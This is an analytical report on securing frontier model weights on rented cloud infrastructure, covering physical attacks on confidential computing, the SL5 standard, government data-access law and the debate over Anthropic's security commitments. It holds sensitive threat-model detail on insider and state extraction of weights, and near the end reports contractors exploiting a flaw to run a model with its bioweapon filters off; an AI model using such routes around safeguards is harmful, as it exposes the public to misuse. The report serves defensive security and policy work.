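VentureBeat argues that NVIDIA's new racks let customers verify security cryptographically instead of trusting a contract, which is true of the software on the machine but not of the physical security of the room it is in. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers servers using its confidential computing, excludes physical attacks and side channels from what the technology protects against. Side channels are indirect clues, such as timing or power use, that can reveal what a chip is doing.

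AI chips hold the weights unencrypted in their memory. Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but that decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. They conclude that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to recover the weights even with confidential computing switched on. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also listed physical attacks among the risks. Such attacks take skill, equipment and time alone with the machine. An ordinary criminal will rarely have all of these, but a state that has recruited a technician might.

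For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends enclaves that withstand physical attack. Because of NVIDIA's exclusion, a developer can't meet that recommendation with NVIDIA's chips alone. The chips also need some protection around them, which in a rented data center has to come mostly from the host.

### What SL5 requires of a building

The most detailed description of such protection comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the data-center company Fluidstack. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March and covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it is planning for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

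Its central idea is the weight enclave, a group of machines that are the only ones allowed to read the most sensitive weights. It is much larger than the enclave inside a single server. Each weight enclave must be in a single building and may not be networked directly to another weight enclave. It belongs to a wider network that has no link to the internet. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run inside the enclave, and engineers can't run new code there interactively.

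Hardware limits how fast data can leave. The draft doesn't set a number, but at one megabit per second, a thief who used the whole connection undetected would still need about three months to get a terabyte out. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for hundreds of conversations at once. The limit works because a model is much larger than its answers, and it holds even if every other defense has failed. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

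The draft is meant for models that a developer uses internally, above all to automate AI research. A model that the public can reach through Amazon Bedrock can't be on a network with no outside connections. A developer would have to accept security below SL5 for products like that or keep its most dangerous models out of them.

The building has to follow much of the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. People enter through two interlocking doors. Two people with the highest clearance in the task force's own vetting system must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Racks that hold the weights have additional shielding.

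As a tenant, the developer can do some of this itself. It can sign its software, require two people to approve any operation on the weights, and decide who gets the keys. It can also inspect samples of the chips if it buys them or if the host agrees. Only the chip makers can make the chips resistant to tampering, and they need to be asked years in advance.

Whoever owns or runs the building is responsible for its walls, shielding, doors, alarms and power supply, and for vetting its technicians, who will come in often to replace failed chips. The developer could have its own cleared staff escort the technicians, but only if the host lets those staff in. Even a device that the developer installs itself to limit outgoing data depends on the building's security, because it would achieve little if someone could run a second cable around it.

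Developers have the most influence before construction starts, when they can write such requirements into a lease. They could do this in deals like Anthropic Direct and OpenAI's lease with SB Energy, though it is not public whether they have. After construction, they would still need somebody to check the result. The draft lets a company's chief security officer or the site's security manager certify the building, but the draft also raises the question of whether such private certification means much. At a rented site, the security manager may well work for the host.

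### The secure weight module

A different approach is to build the protection into the device, so that the security of the building matters less. Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed secure weight module, a sealed piece of hardware that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations with them. The device would take in requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. It would have no operating system or hypervisor for an attacker to compromise, and it would detect attempts to open it and erase its contents.

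Companies already protect encryption keys with hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. These modules need only fairly simple chips, but a similar module for model weights would need the power of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues set a target of losing less than 10% of performance, and they expect a complete module to take several years. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states will by itself take 18 months to four years.

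A finished module would help most with inference, because in the proposed design the developer writes the weights into the device only once, and training changes them at every step. The module also wouldn't stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The developer would have to trust the module's maker about as much as it now trusts the host, though it could test sample modules in its own laboratory and has no similar way to check the host's staff.

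### What the developer can check from outside

Suppose the technician bribed by a foreign intelligence service copies a checkpoint from storage. If the developer has encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere, the service can't use the copy yet, though it might keep it in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption later. Confidential computing should also stop the technician from using an administrator's tools to look into a running inference server. The developer can check both protections remotely, because it controls the key and can see every attestation and every request for the key. It no longer has to trust everyone at the host who has an administrator's password.

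If the service gives the technician equipment and an hour alone with an open server, the developer has no comparable test. Attestation is a report from the hardware about its software, and it can look normal while someone is tampering with the machine. The developer can ask for camera footage, send inspectors or station its own staff at the site, but it needs the host's permission for each, and a host with many sites may refuse or charge heavily. Without these checks, the developer has to rely on the host's word that two people were in the room.

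The developer also can't make the host keep the machines running. NVIDIA notes that the host can always switch off the power, block the network or refuse to start the server.

During a training run, even a technician with an administrator's tools may be able to read the weights, because confidential computing for large clusters is only starting to appear. In late 2026, a developer that makes the effort can verify much of what a host's administrators can do on an inference server, but far less about a training cluster and almost nothing about who physically handles the machines. For the last two, it depends on the host's care and promises.

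## When a government orders the cloud provider to hand over data

A court or an intelligence agency can order a cloud provider to hand over a copy of a model's weights, however well the provider screens its technicians and guards its buildings. The developer might not find out, because such orders often forbid the provider from telling its customer. No case involving a frontier model is publicly known, so lawyers have to reason from laws that legislators wrote with email and business records in mind.

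### Microsoft's server in Ireland

In 2013, US prosecutors investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. They relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when communications and computing companies may or must disclose customers' stored data. Microsoft had stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant had no force in Ireland. An appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in 2016. Other judges disagreed the next year, including one in a Google case that Bitkower and Orpett cite.

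The Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it as moot in April 2018 because Congress had changed the law. The new law, the *CLOUD Act* (2018), requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control," whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The law article *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* (2020) points out that the Act doesn't define those words. In ordinary lawsuits, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it could obtain the document in practice.

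The CLOUD Act didn't give prosecutors new reasons to demand data. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains, a warrant for stored communications still requires probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime, so prosecutors can't use one to take a model just because the government wants it. The export restrictions that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 were a different kind of order, addressed to the developer.

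The other half of the Act concerns foreign police. US law normally forbids American providers to give foreign governments the contents of communications, but the Act lets the US lift that ban for countries that sign an executive agreement with it. Police in those countries can then send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases, though they can't target Americans or people in the US. An agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and one with Australia in 2024. These agreements can't require providers to be able to decrypt data.

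### Whether weights fit the Stored Communications Act

In an archived manual, the US Department of Justice instructs prosecutors to classify first the provider and then the information before choosing between a warrant, a court order and a subpoena. No court has publicly applied these steps to model weights.

The Act covers messaging services and "remote computing services," which *18 U.S.C. § 2713* and its accompanying definitions describe as providing computer storage or processing "to the public." Renting out chips over a network looks like processing. It isn't very different from what Congress had in mind in 1986, which was businesses sending their records to somebody else's mainframe. Amazon and CoreWeave are probably covered because they sell to many customers.

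A company that leases a whole campus to one tenant, as SB Energy does for OpenAI, may not be serving the public. In 1998, a federal court in Illinois held that a company was not serving the public when it let a contractor use its email system. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity doesn't offer storage or processing.

Foreign intelligence surveillance law borrows this definition of a remote computing service, so the most relevant ruling comes from the secret courts that oversee that surveillance. emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023) quotes the review court as writing that what counts is "the service being rendered-and nothing else about the provider." A company can therefore be covered for one service and not another. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says the provider was reportedly a data center for cloud computing, but its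 name and most of the details are redacted in the published opinions.

Developers wouldn't necessarily benefit if their host fell outside the Act. The Act also bars covered providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of what they hold, with exceptions such as the customer's consent or the protection of the provider's own property (reproduced in the law firm Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*). A host outside the Act could give weights to the government without violating the Act, though it might breach its contract. Prosecutors could also try to obtain the weights with an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which requires no probable cause.

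How well the Act protects model weights depends on whether they count as the "contents" of communications, which get the most protection, or as records about a customer, such as bills and login times, which get less. A file of weights isn't much like a message, but the Act's rule for remote computing covers data that a customer sends to the service and data that the service creates by processing it. A checkpoint trained on rented machines from data that the developer uploaded fits that description fairly well. A court would probably call it contents, since otherwise the developer's most valuable property would get only the weaker protection given to customer records.

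The Act might protect a copy of Claude inside a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock less than an identical copy on machines that Anthropic rents from Amazon. The rule covers data that the provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer, and on Bedrock, Anthropic is AWS's supplier rather than its customer.

If weights are contents, the 1986 law (published on GovInfo) lets prosecutors get them from a remote computing service with a warrant, without telling the customer. It also allows a subpoena or a lesser court order if the government notifies the customer, though the government can delay the notice. The Justice Department uses warrants for contents because an appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires them for email. An American developer could make the same constitutional argument. A foreign company with data abroad probably couldn't, since the Supreme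 Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect foreigners' property in other countries. Its protection depends much more on how a court reads the 1986 law.

### When only the developer has the key

A host that stores encrypted weights possesses the encrypted file and would have to produce it. Neither the CLOUD Act nor the Stored Communications Act requires the host to decrypt a file it has no key for. The large providers discussed this under oath before a French National Assembly committee of inquiry in May 2026 (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). AWS's representative testified that the law requires a company to provide only data that it can technically access. Google's representative said that Google answers judges "even if the material is unusable."

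A prosecutor might ask a court to order the host to copy the weights from a running server's memory. If the server uses confidential computing, the host would have to do something harder, such as tampering with the machine. The likely legal basis is the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue orders that help them do their work. The FBI used it in 2016 to demand that Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then got into the phone another way and dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the dispute, so it is still unclear how much engineering a court can demand from a company that isn't accused of anything.

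### An American developer on an American cloud

Suppose prosecutors suspect an American developer of training its model on a competitor's stolen trade secrets, and they want the weights as evidence. They can go to the developer, which has the encryption keys and knows which checkpoint matters. In December 2017, the Justice Department advised prosecutors to approach a business before its cloud provider if this is practical and wouldn't compromise the investigation. The developer's lawyers can then object before handing anything over, or propose that experts examine the model on the developer's machines, which would be much safer than creating another copy in an evidence room.

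The advice is only department policy, so the department can change it and a developer can't enforce it. It also doesn't help a developer whose executives are the suspects, since they could delete the evidence. In that case, prosecutors would probably go to the host and ask the judge for a gag order. A judge can grant one for several reasons, including that telling the customer would endanger someone or seriously harm the investigation. Microsoft sued over gag orders in 2016 and dropped the suit after the department limited most of them to a year. During that year, the developer wouldn't know about the order for its data and would depend on the host's lawyers to contest it.

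The CLOUD Act changes little in this case because it matters mainly for copies of the weights stored abroad, such as those a managed model service keeps in Europe, and prosecutors could usually get the same weights in the United States.

### A European developer on an American cloud

The suspect might instead be a French developer that has no office in the United States and rents machines in Paris from an American host. Before 2018, prosecutors might have had to ask the French government for help, which often takes months and would give French judges a say. Now they can get a warrant from an American judge and serve it on the host's American headquarters. The host must then hand over any unencrypted copy of the data it has in Paris. If there is also a gag order, the developer and the French government may not be told.

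The CLOUD Act lets a cloud provider ask the court to cancel or change an order for data if the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and if obeying would risk breaking another country's law. The judge then weighs the two countries' interests, the possible penalties, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less harmful way to get it, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703*. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

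This route is open only if the other country has an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights. The European Union was still negotiating one in mid-2025. Without an agreement, a host can still ask the court to defer to foreign law under older case law, which the Act left in place, but the outcome is harder to predict.

A host that hands over weights could also break European law. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access to non-personal data in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. Weights are mostly non-personal data, although models can memorize some personal details. A host could therefore face both an American court order and a European duty to resist it. It would have to decide which penalties to risk, and it might not put the developer's interests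 first.

The EU has a similar law. At the French hearing, Microsoft pointed to the EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation, which lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the provider stores it.

### Surveillance under section 702

Intelligence agencies have also been able to get data from providers under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A special court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The agencies then choose the targets and direct providers to help, without a court order for each target. A target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, but the agency doesn't have to suspect the target of a crime.

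FISA counts companies as persons, so a French developer could in principle be a target, but a developer incorporated in the US could not. Agencies pick out targets by their phone numbers or email addresses, and there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). This system is better suited to collecting messages than to taking model weights, which can be a file of several terabytes. An agency interested in a foreign developer would more plausibly read its engineers' messages, which might contain passwords or design details.

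In 2024, Congress widened the list of companies that must help with surveillance under section 702. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the surveillance courts' earlier rulings appear to have excluded firms that have access to equipment but offer no communication service. The new law, in the text published by GovInfo, adds any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The Senate intelligence committee, in the Congressional Record (2024), called this a "technical modification" to fill a gap that the litigation had exposed. The Brennan Center objected that many such businesses can't pick out one person's messages and would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the equipment itself. A neocloud that rents out bare metal is a good example, since it can see little of what its tenants' software is doing. Section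 702 may now cover it even if a court decides that it isn't a remote computing service.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection can continue until March 17, 2027, because the court approved another year of it in March 2026, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Directives that providers received before the lapse remain binding. Providers can still challenge them, and the court can punish a provider that disobeys. It is less clear whether the government can send a first directive to a host that had none when the law lapsed. Supporters of the law hope to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, but in mid-November negotiators hadn't decided whether to include it.

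If Congress lets section 702 expire, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A private French company would rarely qualify. American agencies can also hack systems abroad without ordering a provider to do anything, so its expiry wouldn't make a European data center safe from them.

### How often providers hand over foreign companies' data

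The providers' main defense is that they almost never hand over data under such orders. At the hearing in May 2026, Microsoft testified that it had never given a foreign government the data of a French public-sector customer and that it knew of one case involving a private company in the past three years. AWS testified that no request, including secret ones, had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Microsoft promises in its contracts to challenge requests in court and testified that it had won a case over a FISA order.

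Google's answers were less reassuring but perhaps more useful. Its representative testified that US law lets it publish the number of FISA requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and that the French team had no more exact figures. He also said Google cooperates when a judge orders it to. In France alone, it receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from the authorities and answers about 80% of them. The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked the companies several times whether they would have to obey an order after losing every appeal, and noted that only Google gave a clear answer.

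Microsoft had been clearer a year earlier, in June 2025, when a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, the company's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's consent. "No," he said, "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before," in the translation Kunert gives. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, he explained that Microsoft provides data if compelled to. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that Microsoft can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded and has to ask the US authorities before it tells the customer.

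Carniaux also testified that recent requests had affected no European company, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2026 mention of a private company, unless that case came later or involved a company outside Europe. Either way, the numbers are very small, which is believable because prosecutors seldom need a foreign company's files and have reason to ask the company first. But the numbers come mostly from ordinary criminal investigations. A frontier model would interest a government much more than a supplier's invoices, so a low count in the past is weak evidence about future demands for model weights.

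### Sovereign clouds and customer-held keys

French politicians would rather not depend on the providers' restraint. The French Senate's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route* summarizes a Senate report that called putting the national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud a clear error and possibly a political failing. A French host appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The platform's move off Microsoft's cloud began only recently, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

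A "sovereign" cloud is supposed to be free of foreign control, but providers use the word for quite different arrangements. The last column below is an inference from the CLOUD Act's wording, which no court has applied to these services.

| Arrangement | Who owns and runs it | What an order to the American company could probably obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region | American provider | Whatever the provider can read |
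| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon owns it; European staff run it separately from AWS's other regions | Possibly the same, if ownership counts as control |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini, with Microsoft's technology | Nothing directly, since Microsoft has no stake or operational control |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google's technology | Nothing directly, since Google has only a non-voting observer's seat |
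| Customer-held keys on an American cloud | American provider runs the machines | Encrypted files, and anything it can read while the machines are running |

Separate ownership is a better legal defense than European staff or buildings, because the Act's reach depends on which company controls the data. The protection is incomplete, since the Act also applies to foreign providers under American courts' jurisdiction, and Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States. Bleu and S3NS also need software from Microsoft and Google, so a government could in theory try to interfere through an update, though that would be a far more aggressive demand than a request for files.

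Customer-held keys may be more practical for a developer than a sovereign cloud, because they work with hosts that already have enough chips. Microsoft testified that it can't provide data when the customer keeps the keys in its own vault and uses confidential computing. An investigator who gets only an encrypted file has to ask the developer for the key, so the developer learns of the investigation and can hire its own lawyers. A European developer with no American presence could refuse, while an American developer could contest the order but would have to obey if it lost.

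This defense has the same gaps as the technology, especially during large training runs. It doesn't help at all in a managed model service where the provider can use the keys.

### Chinese law on providers

Chinese law also requires providers to help the state. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, organizations and citizens must support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. Companies must also cooperate under the Data Security Law of 2021 when police or state security agencies need data for a criminal investigation or for national security. The agencies need approval under "strict" procedures, but the law doesn't require a warrant from an independent court.

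The same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission. American law similarly bans disclosing contents to foreign governments, though the executive agreements partly lift this ban. The CLOUD Act is more explicit than the Chinese laws about data stored abroad, and scholars disagree about how far the Chinese duties extend to companies' foreign operations.

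The larger difference is that Microsoft can contest a US order in court, and sometimes wins, while a Chinese host has no comparable way to resist a state security agency. Microsoft also publishes at least rough figures on the requests it receives, whereas outsiders have no such figures for a Chinese host. Section 702 narrows this difference somewhat, because the court that oversees it meets in secret and doesn't approve individual targets, but providers can still challenge directives there.

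China has long required foreign clouds to have local operators. Chinese companies run Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud regions there, much as French companies run Bleu and S3NS.

### Salt Typhoon and the risk of a built-in channel

A system that lets a government obtain data can also help spies. In 2024, American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several large US phone companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to build wiretapping capabilities into their networks so that they can carry out court orders. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information that was subject to such orders. China could use that information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. The hackers also took call records and some people's private communications, and much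 of this theft didn't depend on the wiretap systems.

The 1994 law applies to telecommunications carriers, not cloud hosts, and nothing in the CLOUD Act requires a host to build a permanent way into its customers' machines. An engineer can answer a warrant for a checkpoint by copying one file. An intruder who compromises the host's legal department might learn of an investigation but wouldn't automatically get any weights.

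A provider that answers thousands of requests a year needs staff and software that can find customers' data and export it quickly, which makes those employees' accounts worth stealing. Forging a request is easier. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers posing as police with urgent requests, Bloomberg reported in 2022. A request for several terabytes of weights would attract much more attention than one for an address, and the provider would presumably call the developer or its own lawyers before complying. A gag order, real or forged, would discourage it from calling the developer.

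The risk would grow if the government demanded continuing access to equipment, as the Brennan Center fears it might under the wider definition in section 702. The host would then have to keep open an access path that its customers didn't know about and couldn't monitor, and a state attacker who found it could use it too. Hosts can reduce this risk by making themselves unable to read the weights, so that the path doesn't lead to a readable copy. A government that wanted a readable copy would have to ask the host to weaken the protection, which would also weaken it against every other attacker.

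## What developers promise about weights held by others

Developers have to answer to the public if their models' weights are stolen, even if a host made the mistake. They accept some of this accountability in advance by publishing safety policies that state which attackers they can keep away from their weights. When a developer rents its computers, these promises also cover buildings it doesn't run and technicians it didn't hire. In November 2025, a public argument began over whether Anthropic was keeping such a promise.

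### The promise in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy in force at the time, required stronger protections as models became more dangerous. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to any model that reached it. It first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

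Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The policy covered attackers such as criminals, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams," Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment.

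A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights." Anthropic had widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, in what it called "a minor revision." The exclusion had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The promise therefore never covered a technician bribed by a foreign intelligence service. The argument was about people at the host who act on the host's behalf.

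### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He had sent the company an early version one or two months before. His argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and that includes teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
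2. Weights that needed ASL-3 protection were in many of those companies' ordinary data centers, because their cloud customers could use Claude in many regions.
3. A senior executive at a host could get an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

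Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing what the policy committed it to do, though he didn't think its conduct was especially reckless. He also wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, since a developer that expects its weights to be stolen may hesitate to start an expensive training run.

### Anthropic's replies

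Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that the hosts couldn't extract the weights even if their executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 revision dealt with the concern.

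Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said more directly that the attack Habryka described was out of scope. He doubted the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners. At the models' current level of ability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he didn't think a theft by a cloud company would add much to that danger.

The two replies are compatible only if ASL-3 protections are the same everywhere and don't have to stop a host's executives. Customers who read only Clinton's reply would probably have taken it as a stronger assurance.

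### Who counts as an insider

Most of the argument that followed was about the word "insider." Habryka took it to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA supported a broader reading. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and the people he had asked expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Another commenter searched RAND's report on securing weights and found that it almost always discusses insiders as employees, though one passage gives employees only as an example.

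Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems." He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that authorization.

Under this narrower definition, which excludes only authorized people, Anthropic's promise also covers attacks by a host's technicians and most of its managers. Karnofsky agreed that partners' employees who can touch the machines but have no authorization were in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected, and neither could settle the matter in public.

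### How well the premises hold up

The text mostly supports Habryka on the word "insider." The footnote is attached to "internal employees," and Anthropic justified the revision by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft."

The exclusion of about ten well-resourced groups is a bigger problem for Habryka's first premise. He argued that the exclusion didn't apply because a host's team wouldn't need the novel attacks mentioned in the policy. But the policy excludes groups that are "capable of developing" such attacks, whether or not they use them, and Google and Microsoft both employ researchers who look for unknown flaws. His better objection is that if these companies count, many more than ten others must count too. An ordinary reader would probably have understood the policy as Habryka's first premise does, but a lawyer could contest that reading.

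The second premise is sound for Amazon and Google, although there may be fewer copies than regions, because a provider can forward requests from one region to another. The premise is weaker for Microsoft, because Foundry also offers Claude on Anthropic's infrastructure. But the argument requires only that one host have a copy.

The third premise is the most speculative. An executive would need help from several people, and any of them could report it. Habryka guessed that Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras or trustworthy access logs at the hosts' sites.

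One commenter disputed the fourth premise by citing Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to keep Amazon's operators out. Nitro protects well against an administrator using software, but less completely against a team that can take a server apart. "Without too much difficulty" may still understate the work. But Amazon and Google design some of the chips that run Claude, so their engineers would start with knowledge that most thieves lack.

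Habryka showed that readers couldn't tell from Anthropic's policy whether it covered cloud providers' staff. He didn't prove that Anthropic had violated the policy, and no outsider could without the details of its partnerships.

### Whether a host would try

The risk that a host will steal weights depends on its willingness as well as its ability. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, but only about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. That year ended in November 2026 without any publicly known attempt. This fits his estimate but is a weak test of it, because a successful theft might have stayed secret.

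The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued on Twitter that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain from such a theft. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. Before any penalty, the theft would add about 3% to Microsoft's value on average, so it would pay off only if getting caught cost the company less than about 30% of its value.

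Hodak replied that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and would send executives to prison. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit felonies anyway, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days of the scandal in 2015. On those numbers, the theft would roughly break even for shareholders, and executives would be risking prison for very little. The calculation would change if the best model became worth much more, which Habryka expected might happen.

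The hosts have also become more obvious rivals to Anthropic since then. Fortune (2026) quotes the analyst David Linthicum predicting that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases." SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models, may have more use for Claude's weights than Amazon does, though taking them would mean stealing from its biggest customer.

### What Anthropic promises now

Habryka suggested three fixes, in order of preference: openly exempt the major cloud providers, replace the word "insider," or at least define it. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer has the inconsistency Habryka complained about, mainly because it promises less. The list of attackers, the footnote on insiders and the clause about partners' environments are gone. The policy promises to "maintain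 or improve" the ASL-3 protections but notes that the specifics may change.

The change is larger for state attackers. Version 2.2 would have required security against state-level theft once Anthropic's models could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.4 only recommends comparable protection, roughly RAND's SL4, for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused to meet them could fall behind less careful competitors. It does plan to research security against the best-resourced attackers.

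According to the recommendations, companies covered by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need "to be treated as threats to each other's model weights." Anthropic could then stop treating Google, one of its hosts, as a potential thief, which is close to the open exemption Habryka wanted. But no such regime exists yet, and the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic should treat its hosts until one does.

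In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments about future ones. They came to see the revised policy more favorably because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. Anthropic's argument about competitors leaves out the hosts. Even if every competitor agreed to reach SL4, Anthropic couldn't reach it in a rented building without the host's help.

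In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must disclose noteworthy departures from the protections it describes. The February 2026 report's contents list includes an appendix on "Model weight security". Williams and Freund object that this system still relies largely on Anthropic's own account, because independent review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

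The clearest public statement about hosts is in Anthropic's Transparency Hub. As of July 2026, Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to accept extra security terms in their contracts. They must keep a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. These requirements are sensible for an ordinary supplier, but the large cloud providers already meet them for thousands of customers. The requirements wouldn't stop an executive who planned to misuse the weights or a technician taking money from abroad. Anthropic may have negotiated stricter terms, but the hub doesn't mention any.

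An incident in 2026 shows how a developer answers for another company's staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. Anthropic later described the incident in a Risk Report.

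### Other developers' policies

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with policies of this kind. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. Google needs a separate rule for hosts less than Anthropic does, except for any weights it keeps on machines it rents from SpaceX.

OpenAI rents far more. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists general kinds of security control for its more dangerous models, such as access management and independent audits. It doesn't appear to specify what a host's staff must be unable to do, so a critic would have trouble making an argument like Habryka's against OpenAI. Anthropic got into the dispute partly because it had named the attackers it would stop, and other developers may have learned from this to be vague.

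### What the law requires

A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but it has less freedom to change a framework that the law requires. Anthropic now keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a framework, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

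Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. Claude's weights presumably count as unreleased, because the public can use the model but can't download its weights. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects weights.

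The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the cloud provider's role. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure," which belongs to the cloud provider when a developer rents computing. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories must define which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and take measures such as limiting physical access to sensitive sites. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for developers based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code as developers of their own models, which doesn't commit them to protecting the weights they host for other developers.

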